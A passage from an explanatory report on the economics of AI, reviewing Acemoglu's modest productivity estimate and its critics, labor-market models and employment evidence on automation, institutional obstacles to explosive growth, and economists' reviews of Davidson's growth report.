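| Aghion and Bunel, highest estimate | 68% × 80% = 54% | 23% | 1.24 (TFP) |
| Filippucci and colleagues, 2024, United States | Varies by scenario | Varies by scenario | 0.25–0.6 (TFP) |
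| Filippucci and colleagues, 2025, United States and Britain | Varies by industry and scenario | 30% | 0.4–1.3 (labor productivity) |
| Anthropic, from *AI Economics* | Based on use of Claude | Based on use of Claude | 0.7–1.8 (productivity) |

Labor productivity, or output per hour of work, rises by more than TFP because it includes the effect of extra investment. That is why Haskel and Corrado, who call Acemoglu's method "task accounting", give his estimate as 0.12 percentage points a year. The highest forecast they mention, from the consulting firm McKinsey, is 3.5 points.

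Most of the rival estimates imply a boom similar to the computer boom that began in the mid-1990s, which added about 1 to 1.5 percentage points a year to American labor productivity growth. The dispute with Acemoglu is over whether AI will matter as much as computers did. None of the rival estimates describes an economy in which machines do nearly all the work.

### Why the formula cannot describe full automation

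Hulten's theorem is exact only for very small changes. When a task becomes much cheaper, its share of GDP changes too, so its initial share is the wrong weight. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) extends the theorem to larger changes, where the result also depends on how easily inputs can replace one another and on which industries supply which.

These corrections can be large. Baqaee and Farhi calculate that the corrections almost triple the estimated damage to world output from the 1970s oil shocks. They also find that Baumol's cost disease reduced American TFP growth between 1948 and 2014 by 20 percentage points.

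The table compares Acemoglu's multiplication with an exact calculation for a simple economy in which the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 and workers can move freely between them.

| Share of tasks affected | Fall in their cost | Gain from the multiplication | Exact gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% | 0.69% |
| 48% | 40% | 19% | 26% |
| 50% | 99% | 49.5% | 231% |
| 90% | 99% | 89% | about 2,700% |
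| 100% | 99% | 99% | 9,900% |

The error is negligible for the change Acemoglu considered. But multiplying the share of tasks by the cost saving can never give a gain above 100 percent, because neither number can exceed 100 percent. If AI did all the world's work for free, the formula would show productivity doubling.

One could instead apply the theorem to a long series of small improvements, but only by updating each task's share of the economy at every step. Suppose half of all tasks gradually become 100 times cheaper. If their share of the economy stayed at half, output would rise tenfold. Because their share shrinks as they get cheaper, output rises only 3.3-fold.

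Even the exact column leaves out the process behind explosive growth, in which output is reinvested in machines that produce more output. Acemoglu's model includes this process, but he adds a condition that limits it, noting that output could otherwise become infinite. The condition is harmless in a ten-year forecast of modest changes, but it excludes the case Davidson studied, so a small result from this model isn't evidence that Davidson was wrong.

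### Tabarrok's objections

Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics and technological progress, criticized the working paper for claiming to cover AI's effect on the whole economy while dropping the most important parts with little argument.

Tabarrok's first example is the deepening of automation, meaning improvements to tasks that are already automated, which Acemoglu dismisses in a sentence. Tabarrok replies that electricity, machine tools and cheap steel mostly improved processes that factories had already mechanized, and that growth was exceptionally fast as a result. The technology behind chatbots also helps to train robots and detect credit card fraud.

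Jones and Tonetti's findings strongly support this objection. They found that automation raises productivity mainly after a machine has taken over a task. They calculate that all other sources of productivity growth in American private business, including improvements in people's own work, have together contributed about −0.1 percent a year since 1950.

By Acemoglu's own method, the omitted effect could be larger than his whole estimate. Capital earns about 43 percent of income in private business, so if AI made existing capital 2 percent more productive over the decade, TFP would rise by 0.43 × 2 = 0.86 percent. Much of this capital is buildings, which AI may hardly improve, but the example requires an average improvement of only 2 percent.

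Tabarrok also objects that Acemoglu ignores useful new tasks but puts a number on harmful ones. Acemoglu calculated that manipulative uses of AI could add 2 percent to GDP while reducing people's welfare by 0.72 percent. He extrapolated this from very thin evidence, a study of how college students value TikTok and Instagram. But neither number is part of his 0.66 percent estimate, so the objection applies more to the article's tone than to the estimate.

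Tabarrok is right that AI's effect on science, which could be its largest effect of all, needs more than one sentence. Acemoglu's ten-year limit partly justifies the brief treatment, because a new drug or material takes years to reach patients or factories. AI would have to speed up research early in the decade to raise TFP much by 2034. Leaving research out of an estimate over a longer period would be indefensible.

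Tabarrok's most damaging point is that Acemoglu used results from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as if AI would not improve for ten years. He asks how many 2018 lists of jobs exposed to AI would have included graphic design and creative writing. Eloundou and co-authors allowed for better software built around the models of 2023, but not for much better models. Acemoglu acknowledges that only a larger share of affected tasks would change his result much.

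Tabarrok also sees a pattern of motivated reasoning. This charge is less convincing, because Acemoglu states his main omissions openly. He also left out slow adoption and the cost of reorganizing, both of which would have made his estimate smaller. The article does cover less than its title suggests.

### Which inputs events have overtaken

AI's abilities have changed the most. The writing tasks behind Acemoglu's cost saving took people 20 to 30 minutes. METR's tests showed that AI can now often complete software tasks that take people up to 27 hours. A saving of 27 percent, or even the programmers' 56 percent, is therefore no longer a sensible guide to what AI can do in software. But software is a small part of the economy, and there is much less evidence about savings in nursing, construction or teaching.

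Adoption has also been faster than Acemoglu expected. AI News' *AI impact executives optimism for the future* cites US Census Bureau surveys in which the share of firms using AI roughly doubled, from about 9 percent in early 2024 to 18 percent in December 2025. A survey of executives found a share of 69 percent, and one by McKinsey found 88 percent. Executives may count any use anywhere in the company, so these figures are weak evidence of how intensively firms use AI.

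A survey of European workers allows a rough check of the whole estimate. Human Progress' *AI use reaches a majority of workers in Europe* reports that the share using AI at work rose from 26 percent in 2024 to 52 percent in 2026. About 49 percent of all workers said it saved them time, and the median user saved 7.7 percent of working hours. Multiplying these gives a saving of nearly 4 percent of all working time. With Acemoglu's figure for labor's share of costs, that would be a TFP gain of about 2 percent, three times what he expected for the decade.

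Workers may overestimate the time they save, and they may spend it on breaks or on correcting the AI's mistakes. Savings also vary widely around the median. But if only a third of the reported time became extra output, the gain would match Acemoglu's ten-year figure. If AI saves 27 percent on the tasks it affects, as he assumes, then saving 4 percent of working time implies that it affects about 14 percent of work, so his estimate of 4.6 percent now looks much too low.

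### What the productivity statistics show

Data for the whole economy show less evidence of a large change. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, American labor productivity grew by 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, close to the long-run growth rate of income per person. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported that productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter alone, but by only 0.3 percent in manufacturing. The official release did not explain the rise.

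These numbers cannot yet show which estimate is right. Acemoglu expected AI to add about 0.12 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth, while Aghion and Bunel's main estimate is about 1.2. Growth of 2.1 percent is compatible with either, because nobody knows what it would have been without AI. The difference between the quarterly and yearly figures is also larger than either estimated effect. The OECD's *Productivity growth in a challenging global environment* suggests only that recent figures "may partly reflect" AI.

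Surveys of firms are more direct, and so far they favor Acemoglu's estimate. *New International Survey Finds 70% of Firms Using AI* (Werner, 2026) summarizes a study of nearly 6,000 senior executives in several advanced economies, which found widespread use of AI but little measurable effect on productivity or employment. The workers' time savings and the executives' answers could both be accurate if firms have not yet reorganized to use the saved time, a delay Acemoglu warned about.

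### What Acemoglu has said since

In July 2024, Acemoglu said he would change his mind if AI automated roughly 40 percent of a typical worker's tasks, according to The Irish Times' *Doubts creep in that generative AI can reverse stagnation of western productivity* (2024). Surveys since then do not show that AI has reached this demanding threshold. They mostly measure whether people use AI and how much time it saves them, not how many of their tasks it can do alone.

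Acemoglu repeated his main argument in a July 2026 essay, available in Chinese as Huxiu's *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026). He argues that AI's gains have not yet appeared in the productivity statistics and that AI will be able to completely replace less than 5 percent of work over the next ten years. This is close to the 4.6 percent in his 2024 estimate, but that figure also included tasks in which AI only helps people, so the new forecast is easier to reconcile with widespread use of AI. The new forecast also extends to 2036 instead of 2034, although AI has improved a great deal since the first estimate.

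His historical example is speech recognition. The program Dragon NaturallySpeaking was 95 percent accurate in 1997, but consumers gained little from the technology for the next two decades because of corporate takeovers, poor marketing and compatibility problems. This shows that a technical breakthrough can go to waste, but it is a weaker guide to AI, since the share of European workers using AI doubled in two years.

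By October 2026, Acemoglu accepted that current models have "impressive capabilities", so his doubts about AI's benefits no longer depended on doubting what it can do. In an online debate with the economist Joshua Gans, reproduced in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans 2026), he asked whether AI companies were building "distorted intelligence" rather than superintelligence.

Some economists who expect AI to keep improving quickly also doubt that growth will explode soon, but their forecasts are far higher than Acemoglu's. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) call themselves extremely bullish on AI and think its capabilities have already begun to explode. They still consider growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, because they expect long delays before AI's abilities affect GDP. They consider 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable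 baseline. That is two or three percentage points above the usual American rate, and the increase is roughly twenty times the boost to GDP in Acemoglu's main estimate.

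## What labor and institutional economics study that the growth models leave out

Wages could rise or fall under the 4 to 5 percent annual growth that Moll and Imas consider a reasonable baseline. Growth models mostly concern total output. Labor economists study who still has work and what it pays, and institutional economists study who can use a technology, who can stop it and who keeps the gains. Some of these factors affect only how income is divided, but others would change how fast an economy grows.

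### How output can rise while wages fall

Automation pushes wages down in one way and up in another, and new kinds of work can make up for what workers lose. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, separate three effects:

- The displacement effect: machines take over tasks from people, so labor's share of income falls.
- The productivity effect: production becomes cheaper, the economy grows, and employers want more workers for the tasks that people still do.
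- The reinstatement effect: new tasks appear in which people have an advantage over machines, so labor's share rises again.

Total pay equals output times labor's share of output. Suppose an economy produces 100 units and workers receive 60 of them. Machines then take over some tasks, output rises to 105, and labor's share falls from 60 to 54 percent. Workers now receive 56.7 units, 5.5 percent less than before, although the economy is richer. They would have gained if output had risen to 115 with the share at 54 percent (62.1 units), or if output had risen to 105 and enough new tasks had brought the share back to 58 percent (60.9 units).

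The machines that hurt workers most are therefore those only just good enough to replace them. Acemoglu and Restrepo call these "so-so" technologies. A self-service checkout is a likely example, since it replaces a cashier without making the shop much more productive.

Acemoglu and Restrepo used American industry data to ask why employment had grown more slowly over the previous three decades. They found that labor was displaced faster, especially in manufacturing, while fewer new tasks appeared and productivity grew more slowly. Their explanation is plausible, but they could not observe tasks directly and had to infer them from each industry's output, wages and employment.

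Growth models built on tasks include displacement and productivity but usually leave out new tasks. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do every task people can do), Korinek and Suh (2024) justify this omission by arguing that new jobs recombine old abilities. Writing instructions for a chatbot is a new job, but it consists of deciding what one wants, writing it down, reading the answer and judging whether to try again. A machine that can do each of these can do the new job.

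That is convincing for AI that can do everything, but less so for AI that can do only most things, because employers could design new jobs around whatever it still does badly.

### Technology that replaces workers and technology that helps them

A hospital could buy an AI system that answers patients' calls in place of nurses, or one that helps nurses diagnose conditions they now have to refer to a doctor. If both saved the same amount of money, they would count equally in Acemoglu's ten-year productivity estimate, but the first makes nurses less valuable and the second makes them more valuable.

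The second system also takes some work away from doctors, so whether a technology replaces or helps workers depends on whose job one looks at, and on demand. If a tool lets programmers work twice as fast but customers buy only 50 percent more software, employers need a quarter fewer programmers, even though the tool replaced nobody directly.

Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue in their 2023 book *Power and Progress* that societies choose which kinds of technology to develop. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) summarizes this line of work as saying that institutions shape whether innovation goes into automation and surveillance or into tools that complement people. For example, a government that taxes wages more heavily than machines gives firms a reason to automate even where people would do the job as cheaply.

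This argument works best for special-purpose technology. A developer can design a diagnostic tool for nurses, but a general AI system can assist a nurse or replace one, and the developer has little control over which. The more general AI becomes, the more the choice passes to employers and to whoever can influence them, such as unions and governments.

### When AI can do almost all work

Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them. As computing improves, machines can do more complex tasks. The table applies their production equation to an economy with 100 workers and an elasticity of substitution of 1/2. On any task that machines can do, one machine does as much as one worker.

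| Share of tasks machines can do | Number of machines | Output | Wage per worker | Labor's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 300 | 192 | 1.81 | 94% |
| 50% | 300 | 300 | 2.25 | 75% |
| 70% | 300 | 395 | 1.40 | 36% |
| 75% or more | 300 | 400 | 1.00 | 25% |
| 70% | 600 | 583 | 3.05 | 52% |

In Korinek and Suh's model, wages rise until machines can do half of the tasks and then fall, while output keeps rising. Once machines can do more than 75 percent of tasks, there are more workers than the remaining tasks need. The surplus workers have to compete with machines, and everyone's wage equals the rental price of a machine. But if the number of machines doubles, wages at 70 percent automation more than double, because the people doing the remaining tasks have become scarce again. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and the building of machines.

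They simulate the race in four scenarios:

| Scenario | How machines take over tasks | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year | They rise roughly in line with output |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before machines can do everything |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
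| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, the rest slowly | They collapse, then start growing again around year 9 |

Output grows by about 2 percent a year in the first scenario and eventually by 18 percent a year in both AGI scenarios. But with Korinek and Suh's numbers, the wage in the AGI scenarios ends up at about 36 percent of its starting level. The AGI scenarios would look very successful if output were the only measure.

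Whether wages recover depends on research. In the basic scenarios, technology improves only by letting machines do more tasks. If AI also speeds up research and so makes all production more efficient, wages rise along with TFP. They would have to rise 2.8-fold to return to their starting level, which would take about 35 years if TFP grew by 3 percent a year and about 4 years if it grew by 30 percent. The research feedback loop that interests AI risk funders is therefore also one of the things that matter most for workers.

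Scarce resources have the opposite effect. When Korinek and Suh add minerals that account for 10 percent of income, wages peak after about 10 years even under business as usual, and after about 25 years workers earn no more than machines do. When they let workers differ in ability, they find that a shrinking group at the top can earn more and more while machines devalue everyone else's skills.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more optimistic about average wages but more pessimistic about workers' place in the economy. He distinguishes between bottleneck work, which must increase for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary work, which need not. Bottleneck work includes producing energy and advancing science, while supplementary work might include hospitality, crafts and live performance. As computing power becomes abundant, AI takes over all the bottleneck work, but people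 may keep some supplementary work because automating it is not worth the cost.

Wages then depend on the cost of computing. If a firm could replicate a tax adviser's work with $20,000 of computing a year, no tax adviser could earn much more than that for long. Supplementary jobs pay less than the computing needed to replace them, since firms would otherwise automate them. Wages stop rising with the economy, and labor's share of income falls toward zero. Restrepo's title comes from a comparison with the present. If half of all workers stopped working now, the economy would collapse, but the same loss would hardly affect an AGI economy.

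Restrepo nevertheless shows that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. If they were lower, some workers could move to a zone without AI, produce as they used to and earn their old wages. He states that this argument assumes computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. A zone without AI would also need land, energy and machines, and it would have to outbid the AI economy for them.

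The assumption explains why wages can collapse in Korinek and Suh's model. Workers in the model start with a large stock of machines that makes them productive. Once the machines can do the workers' remaining tasks, the workers lose that advantage and cannot simply go back. Real economies have many scarce resources, so Restrepo's guarantee is probably too strong, although he points out that AI could also help expand the supply of land and energy.

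Restrepo also concludes that AGI need not cause a growth explosion. In his model, output growth equals the growth rate of computing power times a constant, which is about 1.32 using Bloom and his co-authors' estimate of how hard ideas are to find. If computing power grew 23 percent a year, output would grow about 30 percent a year, which is explosive by Davidson's definition. Growth does not accelerate further because Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given. If a richer economy could spend more on chips, and so make computing power grow faster, the feedback loop would return.

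The speed of automation matters for workers even if the end result is the same. If a shortage of computing power limits automation, wages change smoothly and workers shift gradually to other tasks. If software is the limit and computing power is plentiful, each breakthrough can automate an occupation's tasks all at once and suddenly cut its wages. Workers in occupations that AI cannot yet do would meanwhile earn large temporary wage premiums.

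### What employment data show so far

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses records from the payroll company ADP, which cover millions of American workers, to compare employment in occupations that are more and less exposed to AI. The August 2026 revision finds no widespread loss of jobs. But in June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with their peers' employment in less exposed occupations. The gap was 15 percent a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

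A summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), gives the figures behind the 19 percent. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, young workers' employment fell by about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, a gap of 19 percent. Almost half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations.

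This matters because people can move between the groups. Suppose each group has 100 young workers, and 5 from the more exposed group take jobs in less exposed occupations instead. The groups would then have 95 and 105 workers, a gap of almost 10 percent, although nobody was out of work.

Several details fit the displacement theory. Employers have mostly hired fewer young people, not dismissed more of them. Their employment has fallen most where people use AI to automate tasks, and is flat or rising where people use it to help with tasks. Young workers have lost ground in jobs that rely on knowledge found in textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers have gained in jobs that rely on practice. The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms and account for higher interest rates and remote work.

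They still do not claim that AI caused it. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of the trends began before generative AI was widely used. The gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Estimates that allow for changes in each firm's overall hiring point in the same direction but depend more on technical choices.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for the same problem in the government's monthly household survey. They compared the unemployment rate of graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026 with the rate in earlier summers, and with the rates for older graduates and young people without degrees, and found no significant increase. Including graduates who wanted a job but had not been looking for one raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate had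 not risen significantly over time either.

These results are compatible with the ADP data if young people who cannot get jobs in exposed occupations find other work. They could still be worse off, because the other jobs may pay less or offer less training. The survey also includes relatively few recent graduates, so it could miss a modest rise in unemployment.

The best evidence on earnings comes from Denmark. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and matched their answers to monthly government records. They used difference-in-differences, which compares how outcomes changed for workers who adopted AI chatbots with how they changed for workers who did not. An abstract of the study under another title, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, reports that they could rule out effects on earnings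 or hours larger than 2 percent after two years, including in early-career jobs.

The Danish study also found new tasks, as Acemoglu and Restrepo's theory would predict. According to a summary of *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), employers gave workers new responsibilities in overseeing AI, generating content and integrating AI into other systems. The study is strong evidence that the first chatbots had little effect on pay. But its records end in December 2024, before most of the progress that METR measured, so it provides little evidence about what current AI agents will do.

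Other studies suggest that the balance between junior and senior staff has changed more than the total number of staff. *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) uses 1.25 billion job advertisements and 154 million employment records from 41 countries. It examines foreign subsidiaries of companies that adopted AI, because local conditions at a subsidiary are less likely to explain the parent company's decision to adopt it. The junior share of staff fell at these subsidiaries compared with similar ones, mainly because they employed more senior people rather than fewer junior ones.

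*Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022. But fewer contracts ended too, and total employment at firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) found some companies replacing labor with AI at 4 to 5 percent of the cost, but it warns against inferring the effect on total employment from this, because other firms may be hiring more.

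Broad American data show little disruption. Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab examined the mix of occupations over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, and Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* describes a broadly stable labor market. In October 2026, the lab still found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

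None of these studies assigned AI to firms or workers at random. ChatGPT appeared while interest rates were rising and technology companies were reversing their pandemic hiring, and exposed occupations employ more graduates. Comparing workers within one country also cannot detect an effect that is the same for everyone.

Even a perfect estimate of AI's effect so far would not show which of Korinek and Suh's scenarios is under way. Wages rise slightly in the early years of both the baseline AGI scenario and the business-as-usual scenario, so stable wages in 2026 are poor evidence about wages in 2040.

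### Where institutions enter a growth model

Most growth models assume that firms will use a machine if it is profitable. Institutional economists give three reasons why firms may not, or why most people may not benefit when they do.

First, people who would lose from a technology may have the power to stop it. Acemoglu and Robinson give the example of nineteenth-century Austria and Russia, whose rulers held back railways and factories because they feared that industry would strengthen their opponents. They argue that rulers who fear losing power are a bigger obstacle than businesses that fear losing income, because businesses can rarely block a technology without political help. AI may be different, because a ruler might welcome a technology that makes it easier to watch the population and reduces the state's dependence on workers who can strike.

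In rich democracies, professionals may be the more important obstacle. Korinek and Suh discuss "nostalgic jobs", such as judge, priest and lawmaker, that a society may reserve for people even when machines could do them. Lawmakers decide which jobs to protect, including their own.

How long such protection lasts matters a great deal. Delaying automation by ten years postpones the gains by ten years. But if a fifth of all tasks are permanently reserved for people, automation can raise output only about 25-fold at an elasticity of 1/2, and about tenfold at 0.3. Either gain would be huge, but growth would eventually slow again.

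Weak property rights and poor government are a second obstacle, because they keep countries from using technology that already exists. An investor will not build a data center that an official might seize or that lacks reliable power. One effect is that adoption takes longer. Suppose AI could raise world output tenfold. Growth would average about 26 percent a year if every country adopted it within 10 years, but less than 5 percent if adoption took 50 years. The economy would end up the same size either way, but only the faster adoption would come close to explosive growth.

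Insecure property also lowers investment. When machines can do all the work, their number grows at a rate equal to the saving rate times output per machine. If output per machine is 1.5 a year, a saving rate of 20 percent gives growth of 30 percent, and a saving rate of 10 percent gives 15 percent. By reducing saving, insecure property can therefore halve a country's growth rate as well as delay growth.

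The third mechanism concerns who gains from higher productivity. Acemoglu and Johnson conclude that pay rises when technology makes additional workers more valuable to employers and workers have enough power to claim a share. They reject the common belief, which they call the "productivity bandwagon", that higher productivity sooner or later raises everyone's pay. In medieval Europe, better mills and farming methods mostly enriched landowners and the church. British textile workers gained little during the first decades of the Industrial Revolution, and wages rose steadily only once new industries needed more workers and those workers could organize.

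This history shows that the gains can take generations to spread, though in industrial countries they eventually did. AGI could remove both conditions that made this happen. Employers would no longer need additional workers, and workers who weren't needed could not credibly threaten to strike. Their remaining power would come from votes and any property they own.

Who controls the gains can also affect growth. Suppose owners of capital save 30 percent of their income and workers save 5 percent. If the owners' share of income rises from 40 to 80 percent, the economy's saving rate rises from 15 to 25 percent, and in a fully automated economy growth rises by two thirds. A government that taxed the owners to support everyone else might slow growth somewhat, unless it invested part of the revenue.

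| Mechanism | Where it enters a growth model | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Those who would lose block a technology | Speed of automation, or the share of tasks that people keep | Timing if the block is temporary, size if it is permanent |
| Weak property rights and government | Adoption lag and saving rate | Timing, and a lower growth rate while investment stays low |
| Power decides who gains | Labor's share, saving rate and the kind of technology firms develop | Mainly distribution, but also growth if saving or automation changes |

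### Hammond's critique of the explosive-growth reports

Some of the economists who reviewed Davidson's report raised institutional points, and Samuel Hammond developed them at length in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023). Hammond expects an intelligence explosion and a large, temporary rise in growth. But he considers the reports by Davidson and by Erdil and Besiroglu useful mainly as thought experiments, and he struggles to imagine sustained growth of 30 percent a year.

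Hammond's main argument is that TFP, because it is a remainder, reflects courts, regulators and honest officials as well as technology. He points out that when people move from poor countries to the United States, their wages immediately close more than 40 percent of the gap with Americans' wages. Their skills haven't changed, so much of the difference must come from their surroundings. A million AI workers in a badly run economy might likewise produce much less than they would in a well-run one.

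He also relies on work by the economist Thomas Philippon, who found that TFP has tended to grow by a constant amount each year, not a constant percentage. If TFP starts at 100 and rises by 1 point a year, it grows by 1 percent at first and by 0.5 percent once it reaches 200. Major technologies such as electricity raised the yearly amount. If AI tripled that amount when TFP was at 100, growth would jump to 3 percent and then slowly decline again.

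This is a reasonable forecast for AI that resembles electricity. It does not cover the case where machines replace workers, because the stock of machines could then grow quickly even if TFP stayed constant. Philippon's pattern also comes from a period when people did nearly all the research, so it has the same weakness as the evidence for the models Hammond criticizes.

Hammond also makes a version of the bottleneck argument, in which a pizzeria that keeps getting better at making pizza eventually runs out of people who want more, and its recipes are of little use for making hamburgers. His claim that an economy needs human consumers to keep growing is weaker, because data centers, power stations and rockets count toward GDP when firms or governments buy them, even if no household does. He is right that such growth might do little for most people's lives.

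Hammond's most important point is about the speed of growth. Erdil and Besiroglu cite China as a precedent, but China was catching up with richer countries and could copy them. Hammond compares the difference to a car's acceleration. A passenger can survive going from 0 to 60 miles an hour in four seconds, but going from 60 to 600 in the next four would be deadly. At 30 percent annual growth, an economy would have to build as much in three years as it had in its entire history, which would require approving power lines, mines and factories far faster than current law allows. Hammond concludes that forecasting such growth also means forecasting massive violations of property rights and a change of regime.

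That is an argument against expecting explosive growth under present institutions. It offers little reassurance to a funder concerned with catastrophe, because a government that removed those institutions to grow faster could itself be dangerous.

### Would one country be enough?

Davidson had already allowed for regulation by lowering his probabilities, not by including institutions in the model. In reply to the institutional objections, growth modelers can also argue that a single permissive country could be enough and that the rewards for removing obstacles would be enormous.

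How quickly the permissive country can raise world growth depends on its size. Suppose it grows by 30 percent a year while the rest of the world grows by 3 percent. It would produce half of world output after about 5 years if it started with a quarter of the world economy, roughly the American share, and after about 20 years if it started with 1 percent. When it reaches half, gross world product is growing by only about 16 percent a year, still below Davidson's threshold.

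A small country would also depend on others for chips, machinery and raw materials. The few countries that make advanced chips could refuse to sell them, and a neighbor might not wait 20 years while its relative power disappeared. The country would have to be well governed as well as permissive, and many places with few rules offer investors little protection. The reply works much better for the United States or China, which have large economies and a rival to worry about. So obstacles in most countries would not rule out explosive growth, but they could delay it by a decade or more.

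Korinek and Suh's model gives some idea of how large the rewards are. They suppose that a government slows automation to make wages grow as fast as possible. In the baseline AGI scenario, the government does nothing until year 14 and then holds automation back. Wages grow exponentially instead of collapsing, but the economy eventually gives up almost all the output it could have had. Few governments could ignore a loss that large forever, especially if a rival was not slowing automation.

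But a government that protects jobs in year 15 gives up little at first and pleases most voters, and the pressure to change course builds only later. Slowing automation to protect workers is also partly compatible with fast growth. With Korinek and Suh's numbers, the best policy for wages lets machines take over about 9 percent of the remaining tasks each year, about five times the pace Jones and Tonetti measured since 1950, and wages eventually grow by 18 percent a year. That figure depends on very productive machines.

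History gives reason to doubt that large rewards are enough. Many poor countries could multiply their incomes by using technology that rich countries have had for decades, but still have not done so. Hammond's evidence on migrants supports this doubt. Letting more people move would raise world output at once, without new technology, yet rich countries continue to limit immigration.

In principle, the winners could pay the losers to accept a change that makes the economy much richer, but the losers have to believe the payments will continue. Workers who let AI take their jobs in return for a yearly income also give up the power to strike if the payments stop, so they may reasonably prefer to block the technology while they still can. Competition between countries is the best reason to expect such resistance to fail, because a government that fears falling behind a military rival may automate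 whether or not its workers agree.

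## How economists who disagreed were consulted and answered

Several economists raised these institutional objections, and others, directly with Davidson. Open Philanthropy asked for reviews of his work before it published the report on explosive growth in June 2021, and posted eight of them online. Two of the three university economists who read the final version thought explosive growth far less likely than he did. A magazine debate, an essay prize and a system of paid evaluations later gave critics other chances to respond.

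### Who reviewed the 2021 report

Reviewers answered a list of questions. In *Comments on GWP Growth*, Korinek addressed whether 30 percent growth by 2100 was the right thing to study, whether the draft had left out anything important and whether its arguments were convincing. The list also included a note that Davidson would probably publish unless "game-changing considerations" came up.

In his acknowledgments, Davidson thanks four economists for comments and six people for reviewing drafts in depth.

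| Reader | Field | Position in 2021 | Published review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benjamin Jones | Innovation and growth | Northwestern University | Yes, of the final version |
| Dietrich Vollrath | Long-run growth | University of Houston | Yes, of the final version |
| Paul Gaggl | Automation and the wider economy | University of North Carolina at Charlotte | Yes, of the final version |
| Chad Jones | Growth theory | Stanford University | No |
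| Anton Korinek | Growth and labor markets under AI | University of Virginia | Yes, of a draft |
| Jakub Growiec | Growth theory | Warsaw School of Economics | Yes, of a draft |
| Philip Trammell | Growth theory | Oxford institute that Open Philanthropy funded | Yes, of a draft |
| Ben Garfinkel | AI governance | Oxford institute that Open Philanthropy funded | Yes, of a draft |
| David Roodman | Long-run growth data | Open Philanthropy | No |
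| Carl Shulman | AI and the long-run future | Adviser to Open Philanthropy | No |

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a recent graduate who had written about growth and existential risk, wrote the eighth published review and found little to disagree with.

Six of the ten people in the table were university economists with no job or advisory role at the funder. The other four worked for it, advised it or worked at institutes it supported. Most of the ten studied growth. Gaggl and Korinek also studied how automation affects workers, but none of the ten was mainly a labor or institutional economist.

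Neither Acemoglu nor Nordhaus is on the list, although Davidson discusses Nordhaus's tests in the report. They may have been asked and declined, but their absence meant that Davidson answered the best-known skeptical paper on his subject without its author there to reply.

### Jones's objections and Davidson's replies

Benjamin Jones praised the report as balanced and clear, but he thought growth of 30 percent a year "very unlikely". He declined to give a number and acknowledged that he might be wrong.

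Davidson began with history. Growth had already risen tenfold, from 0.3 to 3 percent, so he thought another tenfold rise was possible. Jones replied that the ratio depends almost entirely on the starting point. If growth was once 0.03 percent, it has risen a hundredfold, and if it was once zero, it has risen infinitely. History reliably shows an increase of about 3 percentage points, but nobody has ever seen the increase of nearly 30 points that another tenfold rise would require.

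Davidson agreed with the direction of this criticism and said he was now less inclined to rely on the argument. He still found it somewhat persuasive, because an economist in 1600 could have used Jones's reasoning to wrongly dismiss the possibility of 3 percent growth. He also suggested counting only growth rates that lasted for several doublings of the world economy, which would rule out arbitrarily low starting points.

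That rule excludes zero growth but not 0.03 percent growth, at which an economy doubles in about 2,300 years. The early farming societies in Davidson's data grew at about that rate for long enough to qualify. Another hundredfold rise from today's 3 percent would bring growth to 300 percent, the sort of conclusion Jones warned against. The example from 1600 is a good reason not to dismiss fast growth out of hand, but not a reason to expect 30 percent in particular.

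Jones then calculated that 30 percent annual growth would make people about 1,000 times richer in about 25 years. Americans today have roughly 100 times the income a person needs to avoid starving, so those 25 years would have to bring ten times the gains of all human history. Davidson answered that much early progress had gone into feeding more people rather than making them richer, and Jones accepted that he might have overstated the comparison.

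Jones added that the length of time 30 percent annual growth lasts matters a great deal. A century of it would multiply incomes by about 250 billion, which he considered practically infinite. If Davidson meant a limited period, such as a decade, "things seem more plausible". Davidson agreed that such growth becomes less plausible the longer it is supposed to last. They therefore disagreed partly because the definition gave a growth rate and a deadline but did not say how long the growth would last.

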